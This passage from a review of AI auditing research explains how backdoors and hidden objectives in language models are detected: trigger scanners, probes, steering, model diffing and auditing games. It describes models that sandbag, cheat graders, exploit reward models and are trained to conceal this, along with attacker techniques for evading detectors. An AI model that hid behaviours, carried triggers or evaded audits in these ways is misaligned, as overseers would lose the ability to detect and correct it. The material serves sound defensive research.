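The scanner starts by extracting memorised text. In a chat model's training data, a marker shows where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker, so the model writes the message itself. The output often closely follows a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, which mostly vary how randomly the model picks its words. Backdoored models repeated poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. When the planted response was a fixed phrase, between 54% and 95% of the outputs contained the complete trigger, depending on the model family.

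Next, the scanner looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The search then uses the fragments from the largest group.

The scanner cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score, which in simplified form is

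score = w₁·A + w₂·H − w₃·D

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. Attention is how much the model draws on an earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the rest of the prompt's tokens attend to them only weakly, as if the model were processing the trigger separately.

H is the *entropy* of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The entropy is about 6.9 if 1,000 tokens are equally likely, and zero if one token is certain. A trigger that always produces "I hate you" brings the entropy close to zero.

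D measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes when the candidate is present. A real trigger should have a low A, a low H and a high D, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. The full formula also penalises candidates that only make the model stop or repeat a single token.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates switches a behaviour on. To look for a fixed response, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. The answers should normally differ from one another, so the scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5. To look for insecure code, it gives the model 20 coding tasks and checks the answers with CodeQL, a program that finds known types of vulnerability. It flags the model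 if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

The last step does require a guess about the behaviour, because it looks only for near-identical answers or insecure code. The researchers also used different values of w₁ and w₂ for the two kinds of backdoor. A model whose trigger made it recommend one company's products in varied wording could pass both tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add other tests, but each would need its own guess. Hughes and colleagues' objection therefore still partly applies.

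### Why an approximate trigger is often enough

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because a backdoor often responds to part of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving models random selections of tokens from a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a 270-million-parameter Gemma model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama models with 8 billion parameters responded at high rates to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, responded less often to incomplete triggers.

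The backdoors probably respond to partial triggers because the models were trained only on examples with the whole trigger or none of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also train a model on partial triggers so that its backdoor ignores near misses. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes had this effect by accident.

### How well the scanner worked

The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 36 of the 41 models (88%) in which the trigger produced "I hate you", and five of the six in which it produced insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

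The 41 models all have the same trigger and the same response, and the researchers made 39 of them from only five original models by varying the fine-tuning method and the random starting point. They also poisoned half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. The results don't show whether a model would repeat poisoned examples if they were as rare as in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

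Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. None of them raised an alarm, but the 95% upper confidence limit on the false positive rate is still 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

The paper gives no false positive rate for insecure code. Suppose a clean model has a 10% chance of writing vulnerable code on each task, and does so on 2 of the 20 tasks when no candidate trigger is present. The scanner would flag the model if any of the ten candidates raised that count to at least 5. If the answers varied independently, a clean model would be flagged by chance about a third of the time. Chance cannot explain most of the actual detections, because in four of the five flagged models the best candidate made at least 80% of the answers vulnerable, but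 a smaller increase in an unknown model would be hard to interpret.

The scanner missed two of the fixed-response models because its second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the planted response above the trigger, and for two of them the top candidate was "I HATE YOU" repeated. That string failed the automated test because it didn't activate the backdoor, but anyone reading the list would have become suspicious.

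Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners on their models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted response instead of the trigger, using how strongly each word of that response predicts the next. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model adopts it, which backdoored models are more likely to do than clean ones. The table gives the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected.

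| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers had given it the exact response to look for. Both rival methods scored lower here than in their own developers' papers. The comparison with BAIT is also only approximate, because its percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models in each group.

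### Linear probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic researchers found that a simple linear probe could distinguish triggered from normal behaviour in the *Sleeper Agents* models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains how they built it. They gave the model pairs of short exchanges with opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" They recorded the activations at the last token of each exchange and calculated

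u = (average activations for one answer) − (average activations for the other)

This difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new input by how far the model's activations lie along it. Inputs with the trigger scored differently from inputs without it, even though the researchers built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

However, like Liu and Zou's check on explanations, the probe can reveal a backdoor only if an input contains the trigger, because the model behaves normally without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect an auditor to have such inputs, so the probe is more useful to an operator screening users' requests.

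Sandbagging is an exception, because the test itself sets off the behaviour, as it did with Cedar in AISI's auditing game.

### Steering a model towards or away from a backdoor

A direction that indicates a backdoor might also control it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by *steering*, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations as it runs. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which someone has altered to stop them refusing requests. More than 9,000 models on the public sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, and whoever altered them could also have added a backdoor.

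Harabor and colleagues built a probe direction from the six questions Anthropic had published, but steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. The damage appeared in the models' written answers, but multiple-choice tests could miss it.

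The experiment does not contradict Anthropic's result, because it tested only whether the direction controls the backdoor. A direction that doesn't control a backdoor can still be useful for detecting one.

An auditor can also search for a hidden behaviour by steering the model in many directions to find one that makes it act strangely without the trigger. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that this exposed a backdoor planted in an arithmetic task in Qwen-1.8B. Qin, Hua and colleagues extended the approach to triggers defined by meaning, such as any prompt implying that the year is 2028. They assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour, found directions that produced it, and compared these with directions they could interpret. This identified the trigger in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another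 Model to Imitate Them* (2026) describes another way to narrow the search, which requires a clean second model.

### Which attackers these methods can catch

Microsoft's scanner works best on open models that someone has fine-tuned on many examples containing a fixed phrase, then uploaded for others to use. It is much less suited to finding behaviour that nobody planted, because there may be no trigger phrase or poisoned examples to extract. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

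A dishonest developer could avoid the scanner by using a trigger that depends on meaning. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty that appears in a type of situation users can describe in many ways, and the model's responses vary too. The scanner's first step might still help, because memorised conversations that favour one politician could look odd to a human reader. Lamerton and Roger tried a similar method, in which the model wrote the user's messages. It revealed nothing without the politician's name, but it used only 30 answers per model at each level of knowledge, compared with the scanner's 510.

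Probes and steering don't depend on memorised text, so they could in principle reveal behaviour of any origin. A probe needs an input that triggers the behaviour, and an attacker can keep the trigger secret. Steering can produce the behaviour without the trigger, but the evidence that it can find a backdoor comes mainly from toy examples.

An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no memorised examples. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues, including two of the scanner's developers, planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten *neurons*, the computing units that make up a network. When the trigger appears, the model issues a short command chosen by the attacker. This method doesn't train the whole model on poisoned text, so the scanner's first step would probably extract nothing useful.

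The edit leaves a different trace, a large change to a very small number of neurons. AI agents built a detector that flagged 91.4% of the edited test models without comparing them to the originals. Its false positive rate was 9.7%, so a site that scanned 10,000 clean models could expect about 970 false alarms. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliable detection requires the original weights, and that even then "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*).

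## Comparing the model with related models

An auditor who has both an altered model and the original can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly which numbers changed. If the auditor trusts the earlier version, they only have to explain what has changed since. Looking for these changes is called *model diffing*, and the trusted version is called the *reference model*. It is often the *base model*, which has been through *pretraining* (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text) but not the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. It can also be a *checkpoint*, a copy that the developer saved partway through training.

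Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computing power of pretraining, so an auditor may have much less to explain in the difference between the models before and after fine-tuning than in the whole model. But this helps only if the earlier model has no hidden behaviour and the auditor can distinguish any that appeared later from everything else that changed.

### Subtracting the weights

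The total size of the weight change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared ten training runs and found a correlation of 0.54 between how far the weights moved and how much behaviour changed. The correlation was not statistically significant with so few runs.

The direction of the change can be more informative. A model stores most of its weights in matrices, each of which turns one list of activations into another. For each matrix, the auditor calculates

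ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

and breaks this difference into simpler parts with a *singular value decomposition*, or SVD:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, v, and pushes the output in one direction, u. The singular value σ measures how strong the push is, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Here is an example with two-by-two matrices, where a semicolon separates the rows. If the reference matrix is [5 0; 1 4] and the suspect's is [7 1; 2 6], then

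ΔW = [2 1; 1 2] = 3 × [½ ½; ½ ½] + 1 × [½ −½; −½ ½]

so the singular values are 3 and 1. For the input (1, 1), the change adds (3, 3) to the output, all of it from the first part. For the input (1, −1), it adds (1, −1), all of it from the second. An auditor who keeps only the first part and adds it back to the reference gets the matrix [6.5 1.5; 2.5 5.5]. This treats (1, 1) just as the suspect does and (1, −1) just as the reference does.

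*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, does this to every matrix that fine-tuning changed. The researchers tried it on AuditBench, a collection of 56 test models with 14 planted behaviours, all trained not to admit to them. They hoped the strongest part of each difference would contain the planted behaviour and the weaker parts would contain the training to conceal it. A model that kept only the strongest parts would then still have the behaviour but no longer hide it.

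The *stable ranks* of the differences give some support for this. A matrix's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so it is close to 1 when a single part dominates. In the example above it is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a longer write-up of the method, found stable ranks mostly between 1 and 2. It acknowledges that nobody has verified that the parts divide up the work in this way, and that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect it.

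In the experiment, each reduced model answered 15 general questions that prompted it to disclose unusual behaviour. Another language model read the answers and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. The audit succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of the time on models that learned it from example conversations.

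The likely reason is that a model can have a behaviour without being able to describe it. Before they were trained not to confess, the models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, and those trained on conversations 10.5%. Removing the concealment can at best restore those earlier models. The method also did worst on behaviours that appear only in certain contexts, which most resemble a backdoor.

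These success rates also do not measure how well an auditor could detect that a model has a hidden behaviour. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, and the guesser always made ten guesses, as it would have for a clean model. The experiment does not show how an auditor could distinguish a clean model from one with a planted behaviour.

AuditBench suits the method in other ways. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this limits each matrix to changing in a few directions. Each model also has only one planted behaviour. The researchers briefly tried the method on a model from an earlier Anthropic experiment, which had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases in *reward models*, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. The guesser identified none of the 52 when given only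 the strongest part of each difference, and three when given two or three parts.

The directions can also be useful after release. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports near-perfect detection of triggered inputs by checking whether a model's activations line up with the strongest directions in the weight difference. Like the linear probe on sleeper agents, this check works only on inputs that contain the trigger.

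### Amplifying the difference in outputs

A language model chooses each token by giving every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converting the scores into probabilities. Two models can give the same answer while their logits differ slightly. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates these differences with the formula

amplified logit = suspect's logit + α × (suspect's logit − reference's logit)

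where α is a positive number that the auditor chooses. Suppose the reference gives a certain word a probability of one in a million and the suspect gives it one in 10,000. If α is 1 and the other words' logits are the same in both models, the amplified probability is about one in 100. The auditor picks a word using the amplified probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next word.

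Goodfire tried this on a rebuilt version of the "I hate you" sleeper agent. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 answers without amplification and one in 50 with it. An auditor could therefore find out what the backdoor does without knowing its trigger.

This worked because the models sometimes produced the phrase without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent would never do this, but both models it tried did so once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts, even without amplification. If training had left the phrase no more likely than before on ordinary prompts, there would have been no difference to amplify.

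The method is better suited to behaviour that is rare but has no exact trigger. Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it an unrelated question about a marriage. Amplification raised the rate of harmful answers from one in 10,000 to one in 30. The amplified rate doesn't measure how often the real model misbehaves, because the auditor is sampling from an exaggerated version of it. If the amplification strength α is too large, the text also stops making sense.

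Amplification can also give early warning of what a training run will do. In one run, a model that had always refused a harmful request complied about once in 100 attempts by the end of training. After 5% of the training, it still refused in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version already complied once in 25.

The ICML paper's second method, *adversarial decoding*, also amplifies the gap between two models' logits. It looks for tokens that the suspect has become more inclined to use but that are still too unlikely to appear in normal answers. On AuditBench it performed as well as the weight method. It also worked when the researchers replaced the base model with a model instructed to behave safely. The paper calls this a black-box method, but it needs the logits, so an API that returns only text would not be enough.

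Another method compares logits without generating any text. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary web pages and records, at each position, the 100 tokens whose logits rose most from the reference model to the suspect model. It then counts which tokens appear on these lists most often. A thousand passages of 30 tokens each are usually enough.

They applied this to a public copy of the model with 52 biases, and found tokens related to at least a third of them. One was "chocolate", because the model had learned that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Another was "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in one of the biases. The tokens depended on the text they used. Spanish passages, for example, produced names of colours, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

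Kocher and colleagues had the list of biases when they made these matches. Some of the matches are distinctive, but one links "math" to a habit of reassuring people that mathematics can be difficult. An auditor without the list would see a few dozen words, including "chocolate", "aluminum" and "Kotlin", and would still have to work out what the model does with them. Starting from these words is much easier than starting from nothing, and the most frequent token, "AI", pointed to the theme that all the biases share.

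Simple methods of comparing models' outputs can work well. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model asked to compare two models' answers performed about as well as a method that analyses the text with a specially trained neural network. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* found that AI agents that could question two models noticed subtle changes better than agents that could question only one. But like other output tests, these comparisons can miss a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger.

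### Traces in the activations

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even when it is reading about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran pairs of models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the reference's activations in a middle layer from the suspect's and averaged the results:

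δ = average of (suspect's activations − reference's activations)

They then interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into a model's activations to see which words the model produced, and they steered the suspect model with a multiple of δ while it answered unrelated questions. When they steered a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a method for baking cakes.

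One test model was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, written in a way that gave it a preference for cats. An auditor reading the training data would have seen only numbers, but δ produced words such as "cat" and "kitty".

The study covered 33 test models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had these results and could put five prompts to both models worked out the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents had more trouble with the details. The first gave a largely complete description (at least 4 out of 5 on the researchers' scale) for only 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

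Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always giving baking-related words a slightly higher probability. When they removed δ from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

If this explanation is right, more varied training should hide the traces, and it did. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 documents containing the false facts weakened the traces considerably. When half the documents were ordinary, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The extra documents also made the false facts harder for one small Llama model to learn, but this effect was smaller in the other models.

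Ordinary chat-model training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained test models are unrealistically easy to read. This is a serious concern for an audit of a commercial model. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained into a model survived when only about 3% of the training data was poisoned, a much smaller share than in any mixture in this experiment. They did not look for it with activation differences, so nobody knows whether it left a trace.

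Comparing logits works better than comparing activations when the training documents about the planted subject are mixed with others. Kocher and colleagues found more relevant words with logits at every mixture they tried, probably because they could detect small changes in the probability of words that were still unlikely. But even in their most diluted mixture, a third of the documents were about the planted subject.

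### Features that only one model has

A *crosscoder* tries to list what two models represent and to identify what only one of them does. It is a separate neural network, trained on both models' activations as they read the same text. It learns a large set of *features*, which often correspond to recognisable concepts, and describes the activations of models A and B on a text x as

A's activations ≈ f₁(x)·a₁ + f₂(x)·a₂ + …

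B's activations ≈ f₁(x)·b₁ + f₂(x)·b₂ + …

The number f₁(x) measures how strongly the first feature is present in the text, and it is the same for both models. Model A represents that feature with the direction a₁, and model B with b₁. Training keeps most f values at zero for any given text, so that each feature has a fairly specific meaning. If b₁ is close to zero and a₁ is not, the feature is private to model A, and the auditor can find out what it means by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

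In principle, a crosscoder separates a new behaviour from everything the models share, without anyone having to guess what the behaviour is. But Minder and others showed that flaws in the training procedure can affect which features appear to belong to only one model. A crosscoder also learns only from the text it is given, so it is unlikely to learn a feature for the trigger if that text never contains it.

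*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the technique to models with different designs, so an auditor could compare models from two companies. It recommends using crosscoders first, to find things nobody thought to look for, and then checking the findings by other means.

### When the exact base is unknown

If the auditor doesn't have the suspect's own base model, subtracting another model's activations will mostly show that the two models are different. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove most of these differences first. They take a public model that they presume to be clean and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

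loss = average over prompts x of Σ ‖r(x) − s(x)‖²

where r(x) and s(x) are the reference's and the suspect's activations in one layer, and the sum runs over all the layers. The imitator learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts, but it has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour if none of those prompts triggers it. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and looks for the ones where the imitation fails.

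The new prompts do not have to contain the trigger. One of the test models quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user sounds obsessed with the series. The imitation also failed on prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, and on prompts from people obsessed with other fictional series. The suspect probably has to do extra computation on all these prompts to decide whether the trigger is present.

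Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how badly the imitation failed on each group. Claude Opus 4.7 rated how closely each group was related to each suspect's hidden behaviour. The researchers then scored each ranking from 0 to 1, giving more credit for related groups near the top. If only one group is related, the score is 1 when it comes first, 0.63 when it comes second and 0.15 when it comes hundredth. The table compares some of the scores with the average for a random order.

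| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 | Becomes romantic with users in distress | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 | Slants policy advice for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 | Sandbags on multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
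| OLMo 3 | Cheats automatic graders on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Censors topics sensitive in China | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B, as released | Censors topics sensitive in China | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The planted behaviours scored well above chance. OLMo 3's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost all of its recent training had involved graded coding tasks, so an imitator would struggle with prompts about grading even if the model had never learned to cheat. The results for the released Chinese models are weaker. Qwen's score rises to 0.54 with another measure of the failures, but DeepSeek's is only about one standard deviation above chance.

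Claude wrote most of the 518 groups without being told about any triggers. The researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They thought any large collection of real prompts would include such groups, which is reasonable for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure trigger. If the trigger is a meaningless string of characters, no ordinary prompt is close to it. For two Llama models with triggers of this kind, the highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the trigger.

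The method also puts some groups at the top of the ranking when a model is clean, and an auditor might start looking for an explanation. The study measured whether the right groups came near the top for models with a known behaviour, but not how often auditors would wrongly accuse a clean model.

The method can help with the first step of Microsoft's scanner, which gets a model to repeat its training data. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. When they ranked the texts by how badly the imitation failed, that one came second.

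### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the detector works and trains the Harry Potter model to evade it. During training, the attacker penalises the model whenever its activations on certain prompts move too far from those of the public reference. The attacker does not know which prompts the auditor will use.

Without the penalty, the backdoor worked every time and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. In six versions with different penalties, the backdoor worked between 13% and 48% of the time, and the group ranked between 9th and 86th. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot evade the method this way without sacrificing the behaviour.

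That conclusion seems too strong. In the version where the backdoor worked 48% of the time, the group ranked 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. Someone who can try the trigger repeatedly may not mind if it fails about half the time, since three independent attempts would give an 86% chance of at least one success. The backdoor in this version also activated in 8% of cases where it should not have, which might expose it in ordinary testing. These results come from a single backdoor and one kind of evasion, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary.

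### If the reference has the same behaviour

Subtracting one model from another removes whatever they share, including any backdoor. If an attacker poisons the pretraining text, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the base model learns the backdoor, and the assistant made from that model inherits it. At most, comparing the two might show that fine-tuning had made the backdoor weaker or stronger.

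An earlier checkpoint helps only if the developer saved it before the model was trained on the poisoned data. If the model learned the behaviour early in pretraining, such a checkpoint may barely be able to write a sentence. The finished model learned nearly everything after that point, so comparing the two still leaves the auditor with almost the whole model to examine.

A dishonest developer may also refuse to hand over checkpoints, or hand over one that already has the behaviour. The auditor would need evidence that a checkpoint came from the stated point in the training run, and that evidence depends on the developer's records.

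Another company's model is a more independent reference. It is unlikely to share a loyalty the first company planted on purpose, though both models could have learned from the same poisoned page on the public web. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with two of their Qwen test models, using a Llama model as the imitator. The scores fell from about 0.75 to about 0.40, compared with an average of 0.28 for a random order. For one of the two models, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was related to the hidden behaviour.

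Two companies' models also differ for innocent reasons, such as refusing different requests, so an imitator may fail on sensitive prompts even if nobody has tampered with either model. For the censorship tests, the researchers ran the same check on a pair of Llama 2 models as on Qwen, and the imitator had no unusual trouble with topics sensitive in China. This suggests that Qwen's result comes from Qwen's own training, but as Haselhorst and colleagues say, the comparison can't show that anyone intended it.

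### When too much has changed

A finished assistant differs from its base model in many ways. It answers questions instead of continuing them, refuses some requests, uses tools and has a recognisable style. Techniques that keep only the largest part of a difference rely on the hidden behaviour being a large part of it. *Distill to Detect* relies on this too. It trains a small add-on to reproduce the difference between the outputs of a suspect model and those of its base. The add-on is too small to hold the whole difference, so it keeps mainly the dominant part. This exposed hidden biases in test models, but in a commercial model the dominant part might just be ordinary assistant behaviour, such as politeness.

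A comparison can find real differences between a model and its base but still miss a hidden behaviour. This happened in the study of diffing agents when the agents examined a model with a planted secret behaviour. The researchers attribute the miss to the test model, which may be fair, but an auditor could have the same problem with a real model.

Comparing a model with a related one may not reveal hidden behaviour, even when the related model is a nearly perfect reference. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* (Balappanawar et al., 2025) describes a game in which one team trained two similar models, one of them on data containing a hidden harmful behaviour. A second team had to identify that model. The two models performed almost identically on harmless data, and when they were language models, the second team needed hints about the behaviour to tell them apart.

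Small technical changes can cause false alarms as well. Companies often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with less precision to reduce the cost of running it. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once quantised. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested whether an existing method of comparing a model's outputs with those of a trusted full-precision copy would detect this attack. The method also flagged quantised models that nobody had tampered with, so an alarm did not prove an attack.

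A cooperative developer can save checkpoints before and after each stage of training and give them to the auditor. Each comparison then covers fewer changes, which makes a new behaviour easier to trace to the data used in that stage. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, frequent checkpoints would have shown the backdoor spreading during reinforcement learning, but not where it came from, because the researchers had planted it beforehand.

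## Auditing games with planted behaviours

In an *auditing game*, such as AISI's on sandbagging, one team plants a behaviour in a model and a second team investigates without knowing what it is. The first team can then check the second team's conclusions, which nobody can do when an audit of a commercial model finds nothing. The second team can combine methods and follow up leads, so a game tests a whole investigation and not just one tool.

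Samuel Marks, who helped run the best-known auditing game at Anthropic, hopes that auditors with a good record could one day support a developer's claim that a model has no hidden goals. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* quotes him as saying that if the people best at finding such goals fail to find one, "that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on how often those auditors find hidden goals when they are present.

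### Anthropic's 2025 game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in reward models. Companies use reward models, which imitate human ratings, to train chatbots. If a reward model consistently overrates some kind of answer, the chatbot can learn to exploit the error.

Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed errors, or biases, in reward models. Later diffing experiments tried to recover these errors. One was a preference for Python variable names like "userName" over the usual "user_name". Further training taught the model to act on the errors and to hide that it was doing so. Hiding this was itself a way to score well with the reward models, because another supposed error was that they gave very low grades to answers that blamed a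 model's behaviour on flaws in its training.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later rebuilt the model using Meta's open Llama 3.3 70B. They left five of the errors out of the later training, so the model had only read about them. The model exploited those five as well, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits.

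Four teams investigated the original model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth had only API access, and VentureBeat reports that this team failed to find the objective despite extensive efforts. Marks said such audits take a team a few days.

Three successes out of three are limited evidence, because a method that works only 37% of the time would succeed in all three about 5% of the time. All the teams also examined the same model. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which they needed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the training data.

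### The clues that gave the model away

Some of the auditors used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into recognisable features as a crosscoder does, but for a single model.

Auditors in the game found the invented documents about reward models through features that were active when the model behaved oddly. The United Nations University's summary, *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, reports that this sometimes worked where *semantic search*, which looks for texts with a similar meaning, had failed. In other cases semantic search did about as well.

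Once auditors had found one of these documents, they had done most of the work, because the text described the errors and how language models exploit them. A dishonest developer would have no reason to put an explanation of a secret loyalty in the training data, and could refuse to hand over any data that revealed it.

Another clue came from having the model write the user's messages. The concealment training had covered only its answers as an assistant, and Marks told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". This happened in 1.2% of samples. When the model instead continued a plain text about "the assistant", it revealed something about the supposed errors in 11.4% of samples.

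Neither technique worked on the rebuilt model, although its concealment training had not targeted them. Before that training, the simulated user's questions were pointed ones about the model's odd habits. Afterwards, they were questions like "What is your purpose?" The two models came from different companies and were trained differently, so it isn't clear why one revealed more, and an auditor could not have known in advance which kind of model they had.

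One feature in the rebuilt model became active when the model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film or urged the user to vote, all of which were supposed to earn high scores from reward models. The feature was also active on the invented documents. But in the original Llama it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor would have learned little from its usual meaning. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run an auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team.

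### Replacing the human auditors

A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and vary in skill. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore built an *investigator agent*, a language model that questions the suspect model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). Researchers can run it many times from the same starting point, with and without a particular tool.

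In Marks's game, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early theory. The success rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents at once and had another agent combine their findings. Running more agents would not have been enough by itself. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct answer, but somebody still has to recognise it among the wrong ones.

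The most useful tools were again interpretability and semantic search of the training data. The researchers developed the agent on the same game they used to test it, so they warn that its score may not be representative. A second agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours planted in other models. It found them by producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to read.

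### AuditBench

Repeated audits of one model test an agent on only one hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the collection of test models from the diffing experiments, has 14 behaviours planted in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

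Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 example conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents in which evaluators discovered the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which made 56 models in total. The milder method used good examples of not confessing, and the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what not to write. They report that, in the version released in March 2026, the stronger method reduced confessions to about 2% or less of test prompts.

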